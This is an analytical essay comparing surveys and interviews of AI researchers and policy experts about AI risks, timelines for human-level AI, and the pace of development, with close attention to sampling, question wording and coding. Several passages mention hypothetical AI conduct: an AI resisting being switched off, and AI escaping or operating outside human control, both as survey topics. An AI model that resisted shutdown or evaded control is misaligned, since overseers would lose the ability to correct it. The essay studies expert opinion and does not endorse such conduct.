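The UCL participants were positive overall, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% saying that the risks are greater. The corresponding figures for the public were 57% and 28% in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

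The 87% combines people who see mostly benefits with people who see equal benefits and risks, so it could include a researcher who thinks AI will cure diseases and destroy democracy. Such mixed views are common. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

Researchers and the public agreed more about harms. Both groups' top three choices from a list of possible negative effects were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later. The team compared its UK participants with the rest and found no substantial differences on major issues.

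Opinions depended partly on where people worked. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of participants in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academics were closer to the public, and even more likely to say companies should first get permission from creators. Having too few industry researchers in the sample could change the overall result on a question like this, unlike on AI Impacts' question about extinction.

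### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The UCL team also asked participants to name their greatest worry about AI in their own words, and received 3,718 answers. RAI UK shortens the question to "What worries you most about AI?", but the full wording makes it clearer that participants were meant to choose one thing.

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and coded the answers by hand. One researcher labelled a tenth of them and came up with 65 codes. The team discussed and refined these, then labelled the whole set, ending with 51 codes, including one for answers that fit no other code. An answer could receive up to three codes. Interviewers code transcripts in the same way, but on a much smaller scale and with far more text per person. The paper's account of the coding includes no score for agreement between coders, such as kappa.

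These were some of the results:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The order depends partly on where the coders drew the boundaries. They defined malicious use as intentional harm, and misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use. Their example of misuse is an answer about AI being "misused in the wrong hands", which another coder could easily have called malicious. A single code combining the two would contain up to a fifth of all answers and be by far the largest.

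The same applies to existential risk. A fear that AI will escape human control might be coded there or under "alignment and control", depending on how the respondent worded it. Together the two codes make up at most about 7%. If each answer had one code, the 51 codes would average about 2% of the answers each, so 3% is a small share but not an unusually small one.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, and present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. The answers do show that very few researchers think of extinction first, even after years of public warnings. This is a useful finding that a list of ready-made risks would not have revealed.

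But the question can't show how many researchers take extinction seriously as a second or third worry. People may also name a harm because they can already see it. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and considers a flood of fake news certain could reasonably answer "misinformation".

AI Impacts' participants seem to have thought this way. Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. In the same survey, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. So the UCL result doesn't contradict that range, although many newspaper readers would assume it does.

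Some of the difference may still be real. AI Impacts invited authors at leading venues, while UCL invited a much wider group, and either survey could have attracted people more or less worried than average. Asking the same researchers both questions, with the open one first, would show how much of the difference is due to the wording and how much to the sample.

### How fast AI should develop

Both teams also asked about the speed of progress. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

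| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | The rate of global AI progress that would make participants most optimistic | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 39% faster |
| UCL, summer 2024 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | About 40% against, 29% in favour |
| Survey reported in November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

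The survey questions differ too much for the table's figures of 35%, 40% and more than half to show a steady rise in caution. A researcher who is happy with the current speed would choose the middle option in the AI Impacts survey, but could well oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" in the UCL one, so some of UCL's 40% probably did not want AI to slow down. Tech Brew adds that participants who considered human-level AI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, and that the survey took place before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

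The November figure is also about frontier development, which a researcher might want to slow while welcoming faster progress in medical imaging or translation. "Slowing or stopping" also covers a wide range of opinions. A total of 53% could mean that 50% wanted slower development and 3% wanted it to stop, or that 10% wanted it slower and 43% wanted it to stop, and governments would draw very different conclusions from each.

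AI Impacts asked participants to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Without that condition, some people would oppose a slowdown only because they expect competitors to ignore it. Sandle takes the November result as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That may be true, especially after two years of rapid progress, but the percentage alone can't establish it. Readers would also need to know whom the survey invited, how many answered and which answers they could choose from.

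### Opinions about unfamiliar ideas

People usually answer a survey question even if they have never thought about it. In the AI Impacts survey, 206 participants gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the time span grew, such as rating a milestone less likely within 20 years than within ten. Grace and colleagues removed these answers, but they could not remove equally careless answers that happened to be in the right order.

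Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts measured participants' knowledge more directly. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the basis of Gates's second argument. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such concepts.

Field concludes that discussions of AI safety should begin by explaining the basic ideas. That would help if people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who think the risk is absurd have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether the knowledge or the concern came first. Grace and colleagues raise the same problem with their own finding that people who had thought more about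 the subject were more pessimistic.

Researchers can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Gates explained to researchers in a few minutes why an AI might resist being switched off, and many who had never heard of AI alignment then raised sensible objections. A researcher in Field's survey could have known the argument from a film or a conversation without knowing its name.

Field's results suggest that unconcerned experts know too little about AI safety, but concerned people may be uninformed in other ways. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of the 671 participants who answered the question said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

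An experiment could help to settle which kind of knowledge changes opinions. A survey team could give a random third of its participants a short explanation of the main arguments for risk, another third the main arguments against, and the rest nothing. Grace and colleagues came close to the first part of this when they summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked participants what they thought of it. About 54% said the problem was very important or among the most important in the field. But every participant who received the question read the same summary, with no counterargument, so it isn't clear how many would have given that answer without reading it.

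## Where interviews and surveys agree and differ

The interviews and survey that match most closely are Gates's interviews and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which ran a few months later. Gates talked to 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, mostly authors picked at random from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. AI Impacts took everyone who had published at the same 2021 conferences, randomly divided them between its own survey and another team's, and wrote to those whose addresses it could find. It contacted about 4,271 people between June and August 2022, and 738 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

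Gates's list may also have included authors of rejected papers, but the populations are probably too similar to explain a large difference in the results.

### Dates for advanced AI

At first sight, Gates's participants were much more sceptical than the survey's respondents. The survey's combined forecast gave HLMI, defined by tasks, a 50% chance of arriving by 2059, which Grace and colleagues later corrected to 2060. Only 23 of the 93 Gates participants who gave any answer mentioned a date within 50 years. Including another 16 who gave a very wide range brings the total to 39, or 42%.

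But Gates had asked about AI that could do every current human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's. AI Impacts also asked some of its participants about jobs. According to Grace and colleagues, their combined forecast in 2022 gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2164, 142 years away. That is within the most common range among Gates's participants who gave a date, 50 to 200 years. So the interviews roughly match the survey's forecast for jobs but differ sharply from its forecast for tasks.

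Neither comparison is exact. Gates emphasised thinking ability, while "every occupation" includes plumbing and nursing, so Gates's question should have produced earlier dates. The survey also averaged probabilities, while Gates's analysts counted people, so the survey's 50% date doesn't mean that half of its participants expected HLMI by then.

Another problem is how to represent people who think advanced AI will never arrive. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each participant's answers. This curve always approaches 100% eventually, so a participant who thinks HLMI is impossible can appear only as someone who expects it very late. Thirty of Gates's participants said at some point that it would never happen.

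### Reactions to the arguments for risk

AI Impacts also showed some participants Stuart Russell's written argument, which combines the two arguments that Gates presented. About 58% of them called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field. In Gates's interviews, 55 of 95 people (also 58%) said at some point that the alignment argument was valid.

The match is a coincidence, since both figures depend on how answers were grouped. Including the 24% of survey participants who called the problem moderately important would raise the survey figure to 82%. If Gates's analysts had counted everyone who ever called the argument invalid as rejecting it, acceptance in the interviews would have been at most 39%. The figures also measure different things, because an argument can be valid without pointing to an important problem, and vice versa.

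The two studies agree more convincingly about researchers' interest in working on the problem. In the survey, 27% thought that working on Russell's problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 40% thought it was less valuable. In the interviews, 13 of the 55 people who discussed working on alignment were potentially interested. Both results suggest that many researchers accept that there is a problem but don't think working on it is the best use of their time.

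The interviews help to explain why. Some participants had other research priorities, and others said they would need a specific problem to work on. Difficulty may be another reason, though Gates did not measure it. In the survey, 57% considered Russell's problem harder than other problems in AI.

### The same researcher in three headlines

Results on extinction seem to conflict more than results on dates. Imagine a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, worries most about misinformation, and thinks the alignment argument is sound but expects testing to solve the problem. The researcher could take part in three studies and answer honestly each time:

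| What the study asked for | Result | This researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A probability (AI Impacts, 2022) | 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | 10% |
| The greatest worry, in the participant's own words (UCL, 2024) | 3% named existential risk | Misinformation |
| A reaction to the alignment argument (Gates, 2022) | 58% called it valid at some point, and 61% called it invalid at some point | Both |

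A newspaper could use the first study to report that almost half of AI researchers see a serious risk of disaster, and the second to report that hardly any worry about it. The researcher is among the almost half in the first study and also among the 97% not counted as worried in the second.

The probability is also easy to misread, because AI Impacts told participants to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Someone's overall estimate of catastrophe from HLMI is therefore

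P(HLMI ever exists) × P(extremely bad outcome, if it does)

If a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and answers 10% on the assumption that it will, their overall estimate is 5%. Likewise, anyone who gave the 2022 median answer of 5% but doubts that HLMI is possible would have a lower overall estimate. The 2022 answers also varied widely, with a quarter of participants answering 0% and a mean of 14%.

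A reaction to an argument also differs from a probability estimate. Someone could agree that a highly intelligent system would resist being switched off, but put the probability of catastrophe near zero because they expect nobody to build one. Gates's participants had also discussed the argument with an interviewer who found it convincing, so their answers partly reflect how persuasive the conversation was.

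### Five sources of difference

Two studies can reach different results because of who was eligible, who agreed to take part, what the researchers asked, how they counted the answers, and when they asked.

Widening eligibility for a survey doesn't always change its results. When AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinions. But all six venues publish academic AI research. Opinions differ much more when respondents come from another profession, as in the two surveys of security and foreign policy experts described below.

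Refusals are harder to study, because the people who could explain them have already declined. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to study them in a survey carried out more than a decade before it was reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They picked 28 people who had not responded and pressed each of them by personal email, and three answered. All three expected HLMI sooner than the mean of their group, which gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but three answers are too few to show what the other 25 thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who also declined, said he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire", which suggests that at least some refusals depend on opinion.

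Survey results can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2022, the survey's forecast dates from questions about tasks and about occupations were 104 years apart. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences. According to AI Impacts, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome in that survey was 2%, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The 2019 team had changed the question slightly, which may explain the whole difference.

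The way survey answers are summarised can change the reported result. In a 2026 survey of national security practitioners, the median estimate of the chance that AI will escape human control within ten years was 33%. *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web summary of the survey, reports this as 33% of participants having "expected that scenario to occur". A median of 33% means that about half of the participants gave a probability of 33% or more, but it doesn't show how many considered the event likely.

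How much timing matters depends on how fast the field is moving. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, it moved 13 years earlier, and the 50% date for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Someone comparing interviews from 2016 with a survey from 2022 could have ignored the gap in time, but a comparison made now can't safely ignore one.

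Most comparisons mix several of these causes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. It adapted the question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the median answer was 5% and the mean 16%. The audience's median before the event was between 40% and 60%, and its mean was about 50%. The earlier survey sampled AI researchers, while the Harvard study sampled people attending an event about AI risk. The Harvard study also added a phrase about AI continuing "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and took place more than two years later. The results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap of about 45 points between the medians.

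### Are surveys more representative?

The table lists the main interview studies and surveys. Where an invitation figure is missing, the researchers did not publish one. The last column is partly guesswork, because only the 2023 AI Impacts survey compared its participants with people who did not respond.

| Study | Source of participants | Invited | Took part | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
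| Hautala and Heino, 2018–19 | AI events, companies and universities in Finland and Singapore | Unknown | 35 | More enthusiastic about AI |
| Chubb and colleagues, 2020 | Scholars who publish on AI | Unknown | 25 | More critical of popular stories about AI |
| Kruel, from 2011 | Well-known researchers and readers' suggestions | Unknown | 37 | Earlier dates for human-level AI |
| Elon University, 2023 | The university's list of experts, who could share the link | 2,000 | 328 | More people with strong public opinions |
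| Gates, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors, plus five recommended researchers | Probably over 1,800 | 97 | More agreement with arguments for risk |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 4,271 | 738 | Unclear |
| McLean, 2023–24 | People working on AI safety | Unknown | 17 | Higher estimates of risk |
| Hadshar, 2023 | Researchers known to AI Impacts | Unknown | 6 | Higher estimates of risk |
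| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 20,066 | 2,778 | Slightly later dates, since fewer people educated in Asia responded |
| UCL, 2024 | Authors of papers on arXiv | 99,516 | 4,260 | Unclear |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | Literature search, workshops and recommendations | 182 | 25 | More interest in automated AI research |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2026 | Its members and partner institutes | Unknown | 362 | Older and mostly North American |
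| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | Professional networks and recommendations | 350 | 111 | More concern about AI policy and risk |

Response rates don't differ consistently between interviews and surveys. Field's interviews and the two AI Impacts surveys all had rates between 14% and 17%. Gates's interviews and the UCL survey each ended up with fewer than 5% of the people invited. The security survey had the highest known rate, 32%, but the people invited were largely contacts of the organisers and contacts of those contacts, so the high rate is not evidence about the views of practitioners who weren't invited.

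In an FAQ, AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. So 15% is good for a survey of that size, though it may not be enough to represent the researchers contacted. By the worst-case method used for Field's interviews, the 48% of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome in 2022 could correspond to anything from 8% to 91% of the researchers contacted.

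The AI Impacts surveys have the advantage of a known sampling frame. The team had a list of everyone it wanted to describe and public information about many of them, so in 2023 it could check who was missing. Researchers can't make a comparable check for the Harvard audience or for a sample built from recommendations.

Interviewers can also recruit from a known list of experts. Gates started from a list much like AI Impacts' and could have compared the authors who took part with those who declined. A questionnaire sent through a researcher's own contacts has the same weakness as interviews arranged that way.

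A second advantage of surveys is that nearly everyone answers the same questions. In 2023, participants answered an average of 96% of the main questions they saw, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. AI Impacts uses these figures to show that sceptics did not leave in large numbers when they saw questions about extinction. Even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out before the end and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the question, the median would still have been 5%. In Gates's interviews, by contrast, 42 of the 97 participants gave no answer about working on alignment, many because Gates had chosen not to ask them.

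### Foreign policy experts

Two surveys from 2026 show how much results can depend on which experts are asked. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The survey collected 362 responses between April and June, of which 237 covered every section. Participants came from CFR's individual and corporate members and from partner institutes abroad, but 84% of those who gave a location were based in North America.

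Their main expertise was international relations. About 73% rated their knowledge of that subject at four or five on a five-point scale, while 39% did so for technical developments in AI. More than a quarter rated their technical knowledge at one or two. Such people are well placed to judge whether governments will agree on rules, but less so to judge how many organisations will be able to build frontier AI, which was another of the main questions.

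On that question they were almost evenly divided. Some 46% expected the ability to remain with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread widely. The answers varied by age:

| Age | Participants | Expected concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

Without the oldest group, about 57% would have expected concentration, which would have reversed the majority. Brandt and Segal note the age difference and say they did not aim for a statistically representative sample. But a headline about what "experts" expect would still depend on how many retired diplomats and executives answered. It is unclear from the survey whether older participants are wrong about AI or have seen other technologies spread more widely than people first expected.

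The group agreed more about governance. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. In a shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that the experts were "nearly unanimous that no one is steering". That phrase overstates the findings by turning a forecast of fragmented rules into a judgement that nobody is in charge.

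### National security practitioners

The second survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), opened on the same day as CFR's, 30 April 2026, so timing explains little of any difference between their results. The team surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions. About 87% of the participants had worked for the US government. Most used a web form, but 16 answered in an interview.

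These practitioners' median date for systems resembling AGI was 2032, 15 years earlier than the HLMI date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. This gap does not show that security officials are more optimistic about the technology, because they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress, and "AGI-like" systems may not have to meet HLMI's standard of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

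Some 87% also put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or more. Only about a quarter put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 that high. The web summary defines such a catastrophe as one that kills at least ten million people. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62% put the loss of control at 10% or more and the catastrophe below 10%. They apparently think humans could lose control of AI without mass deaths. AI Impacts' question about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" would have combined those two outcomes.

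Recruitment probably favoured people already interested in the subject. About 85% of respondents worked on AI risks and opportunities professionally. The survey also received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

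The institute's chief executive and a retired general are less careful in their foreword, which describes "a sample size designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased". Recruiting more people through the same networks would not have removed the bias.

Both surveys found little confidence that institutions are ready for AI. Because their participants were different, this agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. However, both samples were mostly American, and both groups know the institutions they criticised better than they know the technology.

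### Counting signatures

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) covered it the day after publication in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and it later reached 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

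The statement is far stronger evidence than a few dozen anonymous interviews that some people inside the companies hold this view, because readers can see who signed it and exactly what they supported. Its signatories also include people whom surveys of published authors often miss.

The published statement can't show what share of employees agree. It doesn't include how many people the organisers asked or how many declined. If 10,000 employees were eligible, 14% signed, and if 40,000 were, about 3% did. People who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs, found the text too weak or never seen it. The director of an AI watchdog told Nolan that the statement showed a "strong consensus", but opponents had nowhere to sign against it, so the list would look much the same if most of the signatories' colleagues disagreed.

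The signatories also had different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence wrote that the measures would work only if they were international, and warned that a bad version could make things worse. A policy expert who had talked to many signatories told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Short interviews with a random sample of the 1,386 signatories could show how common each position was. Learning what other employees think would require a survey, preferably an anonymous one, since some of their chief executives have taken public positions on the question.

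### Interviewing people who have answered a survey

Researchers could survey a known population and then interview a random subset of the respondents. This would mainly address differences between the questions used in surveys and interviews, because the same people would answer both.

It would also make some refusals measurable. Suppose AI Impacts had invited a random 200 of its 738 participants to an interview and 100 had accepted. The team would already know the survey answers of the 100 who declined. Imagine that 60% of the interviewees had given catastrophe at least a 10% chance, compared with 48% in the whole survey. If 70% of these worried interviewees and 30% of the others favoured slower development, a simple count would put support at 54%:

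0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 30% = 54%

Using the survey's proportions corrects for the extra worried people among the interviewees:

0.48 × 70% + 0.52 × 30% = 49%

After this correction, there is no longer a majority. But the correction can't account for the 83% of researchers who never answered the survey. It also assumes that worried people who accept an interview think like worried people who decline.

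None of the studies in the table used this design in full. AI Impacts asks test participants to think aloud while they answer, which helps it find confusing questions. It also gives some open questions to a random subset. The security survey collected 16 of its responses by interview, but the report doesn't describe any random assignment, so a difference between those 16 and the rest could reflect the people or the method. Some of Gates's interviewees may have received AI Impacts' invitation a few months later, but nobody has linked their answers across the two studies.

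### Quotas, fixed questions and second coders

Interviewers can limit the bias from who is eligible and who agrees to take part by setting quotas by employer and country, such as fixed numbers of people from companies and universities in the United States, Europe and China. The evidence suggests choosing quotas to suit the question. In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, so a quota by employer would have made little difference. It would matter more in a study like Field's, where company researchers and academics disagreed about automated research. A quota by country matters for forecasts of dates, since participants educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. For the CFR survey, a quota by age would have been the most useful.

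A quota can't correct for bias from refusals within each group. If only the most enthusiastic Chinese researchers agree to take part, interviewing twice as many of them gives their enthusiasm more weight.

Asking every participant a fixed set of core questions, worded identically, would address differences in what researchers ask and some of the differences in how they count answers. There is good evidence for this approach. AI Impacts could measure a 13-year shift in forecasts over one year because it had kept its questions almost identical. Zhang's team changed the definition of HLMI in 2019, so AI Impacts considers much of that survey's data not directly comparable. In interviews, three or four fixed questions would take only a few minutes, leaving the rest of the hour for open discussion. They should come before the interviewer presents any arguments. The drawback is that researchers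 must either keep a flawed question or change it and lose comparability with earlier results.

Adding a second coder can improve only how researchers count responses. Guest's team showed that two people can reach high agreement when they work from detailed definitions, and a second coder might have caught some of the doubtful labels in Gates's study. But if both coders follow the rule that one "valid" label outweighs any number of "invalid" ones, they will agree on the same misleading total. Publishing the data also helps, because outsiders can then try other rules. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of the AI Impacts data. He also released the code so that anyone can repeat or change the calculations.

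For the security survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to find themes in more than 1,000 open answers, and team members then read the full text to check and refine the themes. This approach is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if one person had coded a sample of the answers before seeing the models' themes, because people tend to find themes they have already been shown.

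### Asking the same people again

If the forecast date in a survey changes from one year to the next, either researchers have changed their minds or different researchers have answered. Asking the same people again rules out the second explanation. AI Impacts tried this in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them questions they had answered before. The Forecasting Research Institute questions its panel of experts every month.

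Panels can also test for a long-suspected "moving horizon" bias, in which people place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this bias, though its evidence comes from a limited dataset. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the pattern so far. Their 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. A panel could show whether the same individuals shortened their forecasts.

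The institute's panel also asks about events that have clear outcomes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. A common way to score forecasts is to take the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event that happens, forecasts of 81% and 30% score:

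(1 − 0.81)² = 0.04

(1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, so the first group scores better if the problem is solved before the deadline. One question is little evidence of who will be right about AGI, but dozens would give readers a reason to trust some experts more than others, which none of the interview studies offers.

Panels also have drawbacks. People drop out, and those who stay may be the most interested. Answering every month also makes participants think about AI forecasts far more than their colleagues do, so over time they may become less representative of the field even as their forecasting improves.

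### Interviews conducted by AI

In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses its language model Claude to plan and conduct interviews and help analyse the transcripts. The company first tested it by interviewing 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. A tool like this could reduce differences in what studies ask, because it can ask thousands of people the same core questions and still follow up on unclear answers. For instance, it could have asked Nils Nilsson how his forecast of vastly superhuman AI fitted with his very low estimate of the risk of extinction.

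Using software to conduct interviews does not by itself solve the problems of eligibility or refusals. A busy researcher might prefer talking to software at any hour to arranging a call, or might find the idea insulting. The trial shows that interviews on this scale are practical, but describing one's own work, as its participants did, is easier than forecasting the future of AI.

The choice of interviewer could also bias the answers. Gates's participants knew they were talking to a person, and some may have agreed out of politeness. Researchers who talk to Claude about the dangers of AI would be answering a product of one of the companies under discussion. Some might speak more freely without a human listener, while others might say less because they don't know who will read the transcript. A fair test would randomly assign researchers from a known list to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer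 or a written form, with the same core questions in each. Comparing the answers and the number of people who accepted in each group would show whether the cheaper interviews can replace the human ones.
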